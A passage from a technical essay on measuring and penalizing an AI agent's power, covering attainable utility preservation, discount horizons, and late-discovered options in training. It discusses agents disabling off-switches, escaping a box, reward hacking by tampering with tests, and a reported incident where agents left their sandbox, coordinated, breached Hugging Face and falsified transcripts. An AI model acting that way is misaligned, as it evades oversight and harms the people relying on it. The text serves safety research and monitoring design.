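Self-reference also makes power harder to measure, because the measurement can lead people to change the agent's power. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping a road while the builders look at the map and deliberately build something else. Similarly, if administrators gave the agent more permissions whenever its measured power was low, a low measurement would soon be out of date.

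This argument rules out a perfect model, but an office agent doesn't need to model every atom of the office to know what its account can do. The argument doesn't establish how large the error in measured power will be.

### Which guarantees survive

Demski and Garrabrant explain that one useful guarantee doesn't need a true model. A prediction's *log-loss* is the negative logarithm of the probability that the agent gave to what happened. If the prior probability of a model $h$ is $\pi(h)$, a Bayesian agent's total log-loss exceeds that of $h$ by at most $\log(1/\pi(h))$, however long it runs. The table applies this guarantee, and several that fail, to the lever agent with its 99 models.

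| Property | If no model in the class is true | In the lever example |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions nearly as good as the best model's | Guaranteed | The agent's total loss is at most 6.6 bits above the one-half model's |
| Beliefs that settle down | Not guaranteed | They settle on one half |
| Calibrated probabilities | Not guaranteed | The average is right, but the agent is wrong about even steps and about odd steps |
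| Correct causal structure | Not guaranteed | No model includes the effect of timing |
| Near-optimal actions | Existing proofs for AIXI don't apply | The agent has no reason to wait for an even step |

The guarantee compares the agent only with models in its class. Over 1,000 pulls, the agent's total loss is between 1,000 and 1,007 bits, while a model that represented the timing would have zero loss. The guarantee also concerns prediction, but a power penalty requires an estimate of how well the agent could act.

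Newer work extends the guarantees without removing that gap. Vituri and Feder (2026), in *Misspecified Universal Learning*, derive the learner with the best worst-case log-loss relative to its class when the truth lies in some larger class. Someone still has to specify the larger class, and the result is again about prediction. Esponda and Pouzo, in *Berk-Nash Rationalizability*, address actions as well, showing that every action a misspecified learner keeps taking belongs to a set in which each action is best under some belief that fits data generated by actions in the set. But finding that set requires knowing the true process, so the result would help a tester who understands the environment better than the agent does.

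### Detect the misfit and enlarge the class

A purely Bayesian agent can never come to give positive probability to a process outside its prior (Fudenberg and Lanzani, 2023), so it can't learn through updating that its whole class of models is wrong. It needs a separate test to check for that.

Checking for patterns in an agent's errors can reveal a wrong model that comparing predicted and actual success rates would miss. The lever agent predicts 50 per cent success and half its pulls work, so the rates match, but its results alternate between success and failure. If each pull succeeded independently with the same fixed probability, the chance of 20 results alternating perfectly would be at most 1 in 524,288, whatever that probability was. Twenty pulls are therefore enough to reject every model that treats the pulls this way.

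The designer can then let the success probability differ between even and odd steps. If the agent starts with a uniform prior over both probabilities, its estimate of the chance of success on an even step after the same 20 pulls is 11/12, and the value of one well-timed pull rises from 0.5 to 0.92. But this works only if the agent recorded when each pull happened. The old models needed only the number of successes and failures, and an agent that stored only those totals would have to start again.

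The new model class may be wrong too. If the lever worked on every third step, it would work on a third of even steps and a third of odd steps, so the agent would become confident that timing made no difference. Pattern tests also can't find a cause that leaves no trace in the records. If the lever depended on an unpredictable signal that the agent couldn't see, the results would look random until somebody gave the agent a sensor for it.

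### Extend beliefs to new possibilities

When an agent discovers something it had never considered, it has to give the discovery a probability, and Bayes' rule can't raise a probability from zero. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose a rule for this case. They define a state as an assignment of one consequence to each available act. With two acts and two consequences, there are four states. Discovering a third consequence raises the number to nine. Discovering a third act instead raises it to eight, because each old state splits in two.

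Karni and Vierø's rule preserves the relative probabilities of the old possibilities. The old states all lose probability in the same proportion when a new consequence creates new states, or when the agent learns that a known act can have a known consequence it had thought impossible. If a new act splits the old states, the probabilities of the groups that replace them keep the old ratios. Karni and Vierø derive the rule from assumptions about consistent choice, chiefly that a discovery shouldn't change how the agent ranks options that differ only in the old states.

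Suppose that before opening the account, the office agent hears that accounts can sometimes run jobs on a cluster. It gives this possibility a probability $p$ and scales down its other probabilities. The agent should decline if $p$ is above about 21 per cent, as in the earlier case where it might find the cluster by searching. But Karni and Vierø's theory doesn't determine $p$, so the agent can't decide from the theory alone.

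Keeping the old ratios isn't always right either, because a discovery can discredit some of the old possibilities. A generalization that Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) helped develop lets a discovery rule out states the agent had thought possible.

An agent could also set aside some probability for things it can't yet describe. Karni and Vierø (2016) model agents that do this and that attach a value to the unknown consequences. Setting aside the same probability for acting and for waiting would weaken a power penalty. If the office agent gives a 5 per cent chance to some unknown option worth 30 in both cases, the values become 11.95 for opening the account and 11 for waiting, and the penalty falls from 0.1 to 0.09. The reserve makes the penalty stricter only if the agent expects more unknown options after acting than after waiting.

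### Translate the auxiliary rewards

Replacing the world model can also leave the auxiliary rewards undefined, if the designer defined them on states that the new model doesn't contain. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an *ontological crisis*. In his example, an agent's goal depends on the movement of atoms, but the agent then adopts a quantum model with no clearly defined atoms. The penalty can't be computed until someone translates the rewards into the new model's terms.

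De Blanc's method looks for a map $\phi$ that gives, for each new state $s'$, a probability distribution over the old states $s$. Applied to an auxiliary reward $R_i$, it produces

$$R_i'(s') = \sum_s \phi(s\mid s')\,R_i(s).$$

He searches for $\phi$ together with a second map in the other direction. Translating a state into the other model, predicting the effect of an action there and translating back should give nearly the same result as predicting directly. The two models should also predict similar sensor readings. The search minimizes the total Kullback-Leibler divergence from these requirements.

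He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and then discovers that there are five. The agent can tell only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. The best map from ten runs matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, so a reward for standing at the right end carried over unchanged. It mapped the new middle square to the old second and third squares with probability about one half each. A reward of 1 for the old third square would therefore become about 0.5 on the new third square and 1 on the new fourth.

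A penalty on learning requires comparing power before and after the model changes, and translated rewards let a designer do this. In the lever example, the reward for opening the door means the same thing in both models, and its value rises from 0.5 to 1 once the model includes the timing.

Translation can still hide new kinds of outcome. Suppose a dead end in the old model turns out to contain two rooms, and the agent can settle in either. If $\phi$ maps both rooms to the old dead end, every translated reward is the same in both, and POWER stays at 1/2. Drawing new rewards for each room separately would raise it to 2/3. The designer therefore needs new auxiliary rewards as well as translated ones, and then has to set $\lambda$ again.

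De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and says it requires too much computation for large models. The method also assumes that the agent's actions and sensors stay the same, so it does not cover an agent that has just received a new tool.

Defining rewards on what the agent senses would avoid the crisis, as long as its sensors don't change. De Blanc dislikes this approach for an agent's real goal because designers care about the world, not a signal the agent might manipulate. The objection is weaker for auxiliary rewards, which are used only to measure power. But auxiliary rewards defined this way would, like empowerment, miss effects the agent can't observe.

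*Natural Latents* (2025) offers a more general approach to translation. It gives conditions under which the hidden variables in one agent's model must be functions of those in another's, and the results hold even if the conditions are only approximately true. The theorems assume that both models make the same predictions, so they could help when a new model explains the same observations in different terms. But the lever agent needs a new model because its old one predicts badly.

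## Choose how far ahead the power measure looks

A power measure can miss an option even when the agent's model is accurate, because the measure's horizon is limited. Suppose an option yields an auxiliary reward of 100 after 50 steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, it adds $100 \times 0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5, to the attainable value. At 0.99 it adds 60.5, and at 0.999 it adds 95.1. This isn't strictly latent power, since the model represents the option, but at 0.9 the penalty is almost the same as if the model didn't represent it.

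A discount factor $\gamma$ reaches roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps ahead, often called the *effective horizon*, though it has no sharp cutoff. The horizon is 10 steps at 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. If the office agent acts once a minute, a factor of 0.99 covers about 100 minutes, but this falls to about 10 minutes if engineers make the agent ten times faster.

### Late payments and lasting gains

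AUP divides the change in attainable value by the value of waiting, and both depend on the discount factor. Suppose the agent can always earn 1 per step on the auxiliary reward, so waiting is worth 10, 100 or 1,000 at the three factors. The table gives the penalty, with $\lambda=1$, for taking each of two options that lapse if the agent waits.

| Option | $\gamma=0.9$ | $\gamma=0.99$ | $\gamma=0.999$ |
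|---|---|---|---|
| A single payment of 100 after 50 steps | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.10 |
| An extra 1 per step for ever, starting after 50 steps | 0.005 | 0.61 | 0.95 |

With a task reward of 0.5, the agent would take both options at a discount factor of 0.9 and neither at 0.99. At 0.999 it would take the single payment, because 100 is small compared with what it could earn anyway over a thousand steps. The penalty for the single payment is above 0.5 only when the effective horizon is between about 25 and 140 steps. A lower penalty outside that range may be reasonable if the payment is money, but it is worrying if the auxiliary reward records something like a successful copy of the agent's own files as a single payment.

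Turner and colleagues defined AUP with the same discount factor for the task and the auxiliary rewards. This gives some protection, since an agent that gives a late payoff little weight in its penalty also has little reason to pursue that payoff for its task. But the agent may take the option for another reason, as the office agent does when it opens its account for an immediate 0.5. If the designer later raises the discount factor to 0.99, the agent already has the option and is not penalized for the 60.5, just as it was not penalized for the cluster when it learned of it on Wednesday.

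### A key and a step limit

Empowerment with a limit of $n$ steps completely leaves out effects that take more than $n$ steps to produce. For example, suppose an agent is at the left end of a corridor of ten squares, with a locked door at the right end and a long passage beyond it. At each step the agent can move left, move right or stay put. It has just picked up the key and can't drop it.

With a limit of nine steps, the agent can reach the same ten squares whether or not it has the key. Its empowerment is $\log_2 10$, or 3.32 bits, in both cases. With a limit of 20 steps, the key lets it reach 21 squares, which raises its empowerment to 4.39 bits.

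Under the nine-step limit, the key starts to raise the agent's measured empowerment when the agent walks toward the door. Its first step to the right brings an eleventh square within reach and adds 0.14 bits compared with standing still. A penalty on empowerment would therefore penalize the walk, but by then the agent already has the key. The penalty wouldn't apply if somebody else carried the agent to the door.

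### Two different horizons

The discount factor or step limit sets how far ahead the agent can imagine pursuing an auxiliary goal. A second setting controls how long the agent waits in the simulation before the measure compares its prospects. In the earlier off-switch example, this wait was too short, and raising the discount factor wouldn't have fixed that.

Turner's first version of AUP, in 2018, scored each auxiliary goal by the best the agent could expect over a fixed horizon of the next $m$ steps. He suggested making $m$ at least as long as the agent's working period, which might be 100 years. The penalty was the larger of two figures. One compared the agent's prospects immediately after acting, and the other compared them after it had waited out the rest of its plan. The second figure could capture delayed effects, and the first could capture gains that fade during the wait, such as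 a temporary self-improvement.

A fixed end date also gives the agent a reason to delay. Turner noted that the penalty captures less long-term impact as the end approaches, and that an agent might delay an effect until after the end date. In one of his small grid worlds, the agent had to cross a dog's path. It waited until near the end of its plan, when the simulation would no longer have it blocking the dog for long.

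In a later post, *penalizing impact via attainable utility preservation*, Turner treated the finite horizon as an obstacle to practical use. Discounted Q-values have no fixed horizon, and an agent can learn them from experience. But the learned version compared acting with waiting for only one step.

Turner returned to the problem in 2020 with a thought experiment that compares acting and then waiting a week with only waiting a week. The auxiliary reward was 1 whenever the agent was switched on and 0 otherwise. He thought this comparison would penalize all the classic scenarios in which an AI system takes over. It would penalize an agent for disabling an off-switch that its designers plan to use later that week. But if the designers plan to use the switch in eight days, the agent could wait the full week and still have time to disable it, so the comparison would show little gain from disabling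 it earlier. The formula he then proposed again used a single step, and he acknowledged that it would barely penalize an agent for preventing a shutdown five minutes away.

Krakovna and colleagues avoid choosing one moment for the comparison. They simulate inaction from the state after the action and from the state after waiting, then average the attainable value along each simulation. For an auxiliary goal $x$, they define the *rollout value* of a state as

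$$RV_x(s_t) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\, V_x\big(s^{(t)}_{t+k}\big),$$

where $s^{(t)}_{t+k}$ is the state after $k$ steps of doing nothing. The penalty compares the two rollout values. Their objection to a comparison at a single later step is that it misses anything that happens afterwards.

The table below applies the three comparisons to an agent that disables its off-switch. Each percentage is the measured gain as a share of everything the agent could attain by staying on. The percentages are calculated from the formulas, ignoring the step it takes to disable the switch and assuming the penalty counts gains as well as losses.

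| Shutdown is due in | Compare after 1 step | Compare after 9 steps | Average with $\gamma=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | Almost 0 | 100 per cent | 98 per cent |
| 50 steps | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 61 per cent |
| 500 steps | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 0.7 per cent |

Averaging also detects some temporary effects. If an action gives the agent extra access only during steps 3 to 7, a comparison at step 9 shows no difference, but the average includes about 5 per cent of the gain.

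None of these comparisons gives the agent a reason to undo a delayed effect it has already started. Suppose the office agent schedules an upgrade to its permissions for next week. A long enough simulation penalizes the scheduling. But once scheduled, the upgrade will happen if the agent does nothing, so AUP's stepwise baseline would penalize the agent for cancelling it.

### Experiments that varied the horizon

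Turner and colleagues varied the discount factor for the version of AUP that learns without a world model. In the grid where the agent could irreversibly push a crate into a corner, a factor of about 0.996 worked best. Low factors made the penalty too strict, because the auxiliary values depended heavily on the agent's immediate surroundings and even ordinary movement changed them a lot. A short horizon can therefore exaggerate small changes nearby and miss large ones further off. Performance also fell as the factor approached 1, because the agent needed more experience to learn the auxiliary values.

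They found that the length of the simulated wait made no difference to their planning agents as long as it covered the relevant events. Those events came quickly, since episodes lasted at most 20 steps and the off-switch took effect after two. At a discount factor of 0.996, a reward 20 steps away still counts for 92 per cent of its value, so the experiments included no option as heavily discounted as the one whose reward comes after 50 steps at a factor of 0.9.

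Krakovna and colleagues compared a reachability discount of 0.99 with no discount. Without discounting, their measure depends only on whether the agent can reach a state, however long it takes. In the vase example with the inaction baseline, the agent put the rescued vase back on the belt under the discounted measure. Under the undiscounted measure that counted only losses, it left the vase alone, because moving the vase was reversible and so carried no penalty. With the stepwise baseline, the agent behaved well under both measures.

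Removing the discount has a serious drawback for a power penalty, because an undiscounted reachability measure ignores speed. If the cluster cuts a job from a month to an hour, the agent can reach the same results either way, so the measure would count the cluster as no gain. Krakovna and colleagues did not test attainable utility without discounting, because they had trouble getting the values to converge. They also did not test their averaged simulations on the off-switch environment, because their implementation required a deterministic environment and the off-switch environment is not deterministic.

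### What a longer horizon costs

An agent with five actions has about 2 million possible nine-step sequences and about $10^{35}$ possible 50-step sequences. Planning methods that reuse calculations for each state avoid listing every sequence, but they still have to calculate more steps when the horizon is longer. To cover 99 per cent of the total weight of future rewards, a simulation needs 44 steps at a discount factor of 0.9, 459 at 0.99 and 4,603 at 0.999.

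Errors in the model also accumulate. A model that predicts each step correctly 99 per cent of the time, with independent errors, gets a whole 50-step sequence right 61 per cent of the time and a 500-step sequence right less than 1 per cent of the time. Many of those mistakes won't matter, but a standard worst-case bound on the error in an attainable value grows with the square of the effective horizon. Raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 makes that bound about a hundred times larger, while the values themselves grow only about tenfold.

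*On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) treats the choice of discount factor as a trade-off between bias and variance. A short horizon adds bias because it leaves out later rewards, while a long one makes the result more sensitive to chance variation in the data used to learn the agent's model. The results support the idea that a shorter horizon can be better for planning a task, especially when the agent can't see the full state of its environment. In a power penalty, however, a short horizon hides late options, so a designer who shortens it may make the estimate more reliable but the measure less useful.

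### When a capable agent's value hardly changes

Even with a perfect model and unlimited computation, a very long horizon can make a real gain in power look small. Turner pointed out that putting a superintelligent agent in a box barely reduces the most it could achieve, because its best plan includes getting out. He asked whether anything short of shutdown would change its optimal power much.

Suppose the agent can get out of its box in 50 steps and then earn 1 per step for ever. Somebody offers to let it out immediately, and the offer lapses if it waits. The penalty for accepting is

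$$\frac{1-\gamma^{50}}{\gamma^{50}},$$

which is 193 at a discount factor of 0.9, 0.65 at 0.99, 0.05 at 0.999 and 0.005 at 0.9999. The longer the horizon, the less a head start of 50 steps matters to the calculation, though it could matter a great deal to people who needed those 50 steps to intervene.

A long horizon that fails for a strong agent could still work for a weaker one. If the weaker agent's model contains no way out of the box, letting it out greatly changes its modelled power at any horizon.

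Turner also thought that equal changes in attainable value could differ greatly in danger. On a scale from 0 to 1, an agent might go from 0.5 to 0.9 by becoming more useful to its designers and taking basic security precautions. Going from 0.9 to 0.99 would probably involve taking power away from people. AUP would give the first change a penalty of $0.4/0.5=0.8$ and the second only $0.09/0.9=0.1$. He proposed a different scaling term, since a longer horizon would only push more of the agent's options toward the top of the scale.

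### Compare several horizons

Because short horizons hide late payoffs and long ones hide head starts, a designer shouldn't rely on either alone. The following procedure is an inference from the formulas, and a designer should try it on known cases before relying on it:

1. List the delays that matter in the agent's environment, such as the time it takes to approve an access request or the time until a scheduled shutdown. Convert them into steps at the agent's actual speed.
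2. Choose several discount factors whose effective horizons cover those delays. The longest should reach at least as far as the agent plans for its task. Choose several waiting times for the simulation in the same way.
3. Compute the penalty for each candidate action at every setting, using the same world model and auxiliary rewards. The agent has to plan again at each discount factor, because the best policy may change.
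4. Find the actions whose penalty jumps between settings, and have a person identify the option responsible.
5. Use the largest penalty for each action, but set $\lambda$ separately at each horizon so that ordinary harmless actions can pass. Otherwise the strict penalties on movement that Turner and colleagues saw at low discount factors would stop the agent from working.

How the penalty changes with the horizon suggests what to look for. If it keeps rising, the action probably brings a lasting gain that starts late. If it falls, the agent may be getting something early that it could have obtained anyway. If it rises and then falls, as it does for the single payment of 100, the gain may be large but happen only once. If a penalty appears only with a longer simulated wait, this suggests that the action would interrupt a process already under way, such as a shutdown.

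The designer should extend the range whenever the agent starts to plan further ahead, which is likely to happen often while the tasks AI systems can complete keep getting longer. The longer range should also cover options the agent has already taken. Suppose the agent took the single payment of 100 when the longest discount factor was 0.9, and the designer raises that factor to 0.99 on the same day. AUP's usual comparison no longer registers the payment, so the designer has to compare the agent's position with one in which it had never taken the option. The first is worth 160.5 and the second 100, so the missing penalty is about 0.6, and the designer still has nearly 50 steps to cancel the payment.

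## Watch for options discovered late in reinforcement learning

Even with a well-chosen horizon, a power measure counts only what the agent has learned when it is computed. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and repeats those that earn reward, and it can keep finding new options until training stops. If the designer computes the auxiliary values early and doesn't update them, the penalty omits any options the agent finds later.

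### Why a discovery can come late

Some options require an unlikely sequence of actions. In the earlier example, using the cluster took three correct steps, and an agent that got each right one time in 50 needed 125,000 episodes on average. If the only reward comes at the end, the agent gets no reward for getting just two steps right, so its chances don't improve while it searches.

Skills learned for another purpose can shorten that search. Suppose ordinary filing work teaches the agent the first two steps, and it now gets each right four times in five. The average wait falls to 78 episodes, although the agent never practiced using the cluster. After the first success, the reward makes the whole sequence more likely, and the option can soon become routine.

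Many training methods also reduce random exploration during training. If the chance of discovering an option falls fast enough, the agent may never find it, as with the searches discussed earlier. Options that need several exploratory steps in the same episode are the most likely to be missed, because the chance of finding them falls fastest. A new task that makes the agent explore again could then lead it to such an option long after the designer has stopped looking.

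### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with boxes, ramps and walls. The hiders got a reward of 1 when all of them were out of sight and −1 otherwise, and the seekers got the opposite. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place, but got no direct reward for handling objects.

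| New strategy | Approximate episodes of training |
|---|---|
| Hiders build shelters out of boxes | 25 million |
| Seekers climb in using ramps | 100 million |
| Hiders lock the ramps away at the edge of the area | 110 million |
| Seekers ride on top of boxes to reach the shelter | 380 million |
| Hiders lock the boxes as well | Later still |

The simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground, so a seeker could climb onto a box, hold it and ride it. Baker and colleagues had expected no new strategies after the hiders learned to lock the ramps. Every action needed to ride a box was available in the first episode, but the seekers first had to learn to climb ramps, and they had little reason to try anything else until the hiders locked them. Anyone who measured the seekers' power at 110 million episodes would have concluded that locking the ramps had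 left them no way to reach the hiders.

A small trial run might not have revealed this. With the default settings, the agents took 34 hours to reach the stage where they locked ramps away. When Baker and colleagues cut the amount of experience in each training update to a quarter or less, training never converged. Agents in less varied surroundings also developed fewer strategies.

The agents' reward was a poor guide to what they had discovered, since the hiders' reward kept falling even after they learned to lock the boxes. Baker and colleagues also logged how far objects moved and how many of them the agents locked. Ramp movement rose when the seekers learned to use ramps, but box movement rose only slightly when they learned to ride boxes, so someone watching for a sudden jump could easily have missed the discovery.

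### The Q*bert bug

In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) used an *evolution strategy* to train networks to play eight Atari games. In each round, their program made 798 randomly altered copies of a network, played one game with each, and combined the alterations from the best 50 to produce the next network. The size of the alterations stayed fixed, so late discoveries don't depend on a decrease in exploration.

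In the game Q*bert, one network completed the first level and then jumped from platform to platform, apparently at random. For reasons Chrabaszcz and colleagues didn't know, the game didn't move on to the next round, the platforms blinked, and the score climbed to nearly a million.

They trained three networks on Q*bert. The best of the three averaged 8,000 points at the point labelled "1 hour", and the best at "5 hours" averaged 263,242. These labels assume 800 processors, but the runs used 400, so they took up to two hours and ten hours. Scores in these experiments often stayed flat for long periods, so a flat score is weak evidence that an agent has stopped finding new things.

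The network that had found the bug failed to exploit it in 22 of 30 test games, which differed only in their starting conditions. At that rate, a tester would miss the bug 73 per cent of the time with one game and about 4 per cent of the time with ten.

### Language models that learn to cheat

*Reward hacking* means earning reward in a way the designer didn't intend. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) tracks it during reinforcement learning on coding tasks where a model could tamper with its tests. Without being prompted to cheat, the model tried tampering early in training and failed, went back to solving the tasks legitimately, then returned to tampering later and succeeded. A log of only successful tampering would have omitted the failed attempts that gave early warning, and the middle period would have looked like improvement.

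*Countdown-Code* (2026) measures three Qwen models before training, after fine-tuning on examples and after reinforcement learning. On programming problems from outside the training environment, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's hacking rate rose from 4 per cent before training to 41 per cent after reinforcement learning. Some of the increase came from fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning. The cheating also took a different form on the new problems, so a monitor can't rely on a list of known tricks.

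Teaching a model good values before reinforcement learning may not prevent hacking. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) trained models to follow certain rules or hold certain values, then trained them with reinforcement learning on hackable coding tasks. It then tested them on new tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating or special-casing. The earlier training did not prevent hacking. These comparisons show what changed between two points in training, but not when the model discovered the option.

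*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) uses the gap between two evaluators' pass rates, which could help show when models discover an option. Four models trained for 500 steps on rewards from a leaky evaluator, while a stricter evaluator checked the same submissions for auditing only. If 60 per cent of submissions pass the leaky evaluator and 45 per cent pass the strict one, at least 15 per cent passed the leaky one but failed the strict one. If the gap starts to widen at some step, the submissions from around that step are worth examining. But the models had descriptions of the testing system in their prompts or earlier training, so they didn't have to discover everything unaided. This design follows 2025 work by MacDiarmid and colleagues.

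Tests of finished models are less useful for this purpose. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that the security company Gray Swan found reward-hacking rates from 0.8 to 62.8 per cent among recent models, but those rates can't show when each model learned to cheat.

### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in training runs in May and June, agents that were supposed to work in isolation found ways to communicate and to reach the internet. OpenAI later found that unauthorized communication and probing of the surrounding infrastructure had become more common during a training run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents sometimes earned positive rewards after using unintended methods, which can reinforce those methods.

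The July discoveries came during an evaluation of the models' cybersecurity skills, when agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research investigated. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack.

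An evaluation normally leaves a model's weights unchanged, so in July the agents gained options mainly by finding them and telling one another about them. Wijk and colleagues think the group did things that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have done alone. A penalty computed for one isolated agent, even after the last training step, would therefore have missed much of what these agents could do.

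The evidence about training comes from OpenAI, since Wijk and colleagues did not investigate the earlier training incidents. Neither account describes a power penalty on the agents, so the incident is evidence about late discovery but not about how a penalty would have performed.

An OpenAI team noticed some of the activity in late May, and a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, but Axios reports that on-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. Recording a new behavior does little good unless the record reaches someone who understands it and can stop the run.

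### AUP in SafeLife

The Game of Life worlds mentioned earlier belong to a test suite called *SafeLife*. Each cell lives or dies depending on how many living neighbors it has. An agent earns reward for a task such as creating gray cells, but none for leaving the fragile green patterns alone. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) notes that complex patterns are built from simpler components that an agent has to learn to combine. An agent could therefore, in principle, discover some options late in training.

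In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli trained AUP agents there for five million steps, in three phases:

1. For 100,000 steps, an agent acted at random. The images it collected trained an *encoder*, a network that reduced each view of the world to a single number. That number became the auxiliary reward.
2. For the next million steps, an agent pursued the auxiliary reward, and a network learned its Q-values.
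3. For the last 3.9 million steps, a new agent learned the main task with the AUP penalty. The penalty strength $\lambda$ rose steadily from 0.001 to 0.1, while the auxiliary Q-network stayed fixed.

So the auxiliary values stopped improving before the main agent began to learn. (The pseudocode puts the last two phases inside a loop, which would return to the auxiliary network if taken literally. But the main text is explicit, and the step counts add up to five million only if each phase runs once.)

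The results were good overall. The table compares AUP with the same main training algorithm run without a penalty, where side effects are disturbances to the green cells.

| Task | Side effects, as a share of the unpenalized agent's | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create gray cells, with few green cells nearby | 28 per cent | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75 per cent | Similar |
| Create gray cells, with more green cells nearby | 63 per cent | Lower |
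| Create gray cells while others appear at random | 39 per cent | 11 per cent higher |

A fixed auxiliary network was accurate enough to prevent many ordinary side effects. The experiment didn't test for late discoveries or measure the agents' power.

The formula shows what would happen if there had been one. This version of AUP has no scaling term, so with the fixed network $\bar Q$ the penalty is

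$$\lambda\,\big|\bar Q(s,a) - \bar Q(s,\varnothing)\big|.$$

Suppose that at step 3 million the main agent learns a way to build patterns that the auxiliary agent never found. The network's estimate for the first move still reflects what the auxiliary agent experienced by step 1.1 million. If the network gave that move the same value as waiting, the penalty is zero, and raising $\lambda$ a hundredfold leaves it at zero. The network also assigns values to new scenes the main agent reaches, so the penalty may change there, but the network can't learn from what the agent does there.

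The auxiliary values were fixed 22 per cent of the way through training. In the 380 million episodes of hide-and-seek, the same point would be at about 84 million, when the hiders could build shelters but the seekers hadn't yet learned to use ramps.

Fixing the network does keep the penalty from changing while the main agent learns, apart from the planned rise in $\lambda$. As future work, the paper suggests *off-policy learning*, in which one learner uses experience that another policy produced. This could let the auxiliary values and the main policy train together, so that the auxiliary network also learns from what the main agent discovers. But AUP would still not penalize a gain that the agent keeps whether it acts or waits, such as the one the office agent made when it learned about the cluster on Wednesday.

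### A monitoring procedure

None of these experiments tested a full system for catching late discoveries under a power penalty. The procedure below combines measures they used with checks that follow from the AUP formula:

1. Define effects by what changes in the environment, such as a new permission, connection or running process. Log the first occurrence of each one, with the training step and the state just before it. Log failed attempts too, since they may come long before the first success.
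2. Keep the log where the agent can't change it. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, though only on a small scale.
3. Score the agent's work with a stricter evaluator that has no influence on its reward, and plot the gap between the two pass rates.
4. Save the agent at regular checkpoints, along with a fixed collection of states. Include ordinary working states and the states that came just before each new effect.
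5. At each checkpoint, train the auxiliary Q-values again, starting from the agent's current skills and including the episodes in which new effects appeared.
6. Compute the old and new penalties for the same actions in the same stored states, with the same $\lambda$ and scaling term. Compare the auxiliary values as well.
7. Name a person who will review each new effect and has the authority to pause training.

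The last comparison in step 6 matters because checking only the penalties can miss a discovery. The table applies the check to three stored states from the office example, before and after the agent learns that accounts can run jobs. As before, the offer of an account lapses if the agent does anything other than accept it.

| Stored state and action | Old values: act / wait | Old penalty | New values: act / wait | New penalty |
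|---|---|---|---|---|
| No account, opens one | 11 / 10 | 0.1 | 30 / 10 | 2.0 |
| No account, files a report | 10 / 10 | 0 | 10 / 10 | 0 |
| Has an account, files a report | 11 / 11 | 0 | 30 / 30 | 0 |

The first row shows that the old penalty was far too low. In the third row, the penalty is unchanged even though the agent's attainable value has nearly tripled, so a designer who compared only penalties would see nothing wrong with an agent that already had the account.

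Two networks trained on the same data will disagree slightly by chance. The designer can measure this disagreement by training the auxiliary values twice at one checkpoint, then investigate changes between checkpoints that exceed it. Such a change may mean that the agent has discovered a new option, or only that it has become better at something it already knew how to do. Discovery is the more likely explanation if the largest changes are in states just before a newly logged effect.

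Repeating SafeLife's million steps of auxiliary training at four later checkpoints would add four million steps to a run of five million. Starting from the previous auxiliary network should take fewer steps, but a network that already assigns an action a low value may be slow to revise it. Regular checkpoints can also be too far apart. The hiders learned to lock the ramps away about 10 million episodes after the seekers began using them. The designer should therefore also recompute the values whenever a serious new effect appears in the log, and pause training until the comparison is done.

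## Retest a language model when its tools, prompts or compute change

Testing at checkpoints during training can reveal options that an agent discovers as its weights change. After training, a language model's weights may stay the same for months while engineers give it a new tool, raise its spending limit or rewrite its instructions. Any of these changes can affect what the agent can bring about, so a penalty calculated beforehand may be too small.

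### How the same weights can do more

A language model by itself only produces text. The *scaffold*, or *harness*, is the software that turns some of that text into actions, shows the model the results and controls what it remembers. People can extend an agent's real options in several ways without training a new model:

- *Prompting* changes the model's instructions. An instruction to reason step by step accounted for nearly all of one agent's estimated empowerment in the grid world described earlier.
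- *Tools* give the text effects. With a command line, the office agent can turn one line of text into a job on the cluster.
- *Memory* carries what the agent learns on Wednesday over to Friday.
- *Longer reasoning* lets the model work through more steps and catch more of its mistakes before it acts.
- *Repeated sampling* gives the model several tries, which helps if something can tell which try succeeded.
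- *Fine-tuning* is a short extra round of training. It does change the weights, but it costs so little compared with the original training that a designer should expect somebody to do it.

Repeated sampling alone can reverse the right decision in the office example. Suppose the agent would find the cluster in 8 per cent of attempts. Opening the account is worth 30 if the agent finds the cluster and 11 if it doesn't, so with one attempt the value is 12.5 and the penalty is 0.25. The task reward of 0.5 is larger than the penalty, so the agent should open the account. With three independent attempts, its chance of finding the cluster is $1-0.92^3$, or 22 per cent. The value rises to 15.2 and the penalty to 0.52, so the agent should decline.

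### The elicitation gap

The *elicitation gap* is the difference between a model's performance in a test and the best performance anyone could get from it with stated resources. Let $S(e)$ be the model's average score in setup $e$, let $e_0$ be the setup in the test, and let $E_r$ be all the setups that use no more than the resources $r$. The gap is

$$G(r) = \max_{e\in E_r} S(e) - S(e_0).$$

Testing more setups can only give a lower bound on the gap between a model's score and its best possible score, because nobody can try every prompt and program that fits the budget. The scoring scale also limits the gap, since a model that scores 62.7 per cent can't be more than 37.3 points below its best, but this limit is the same for any model with that score.

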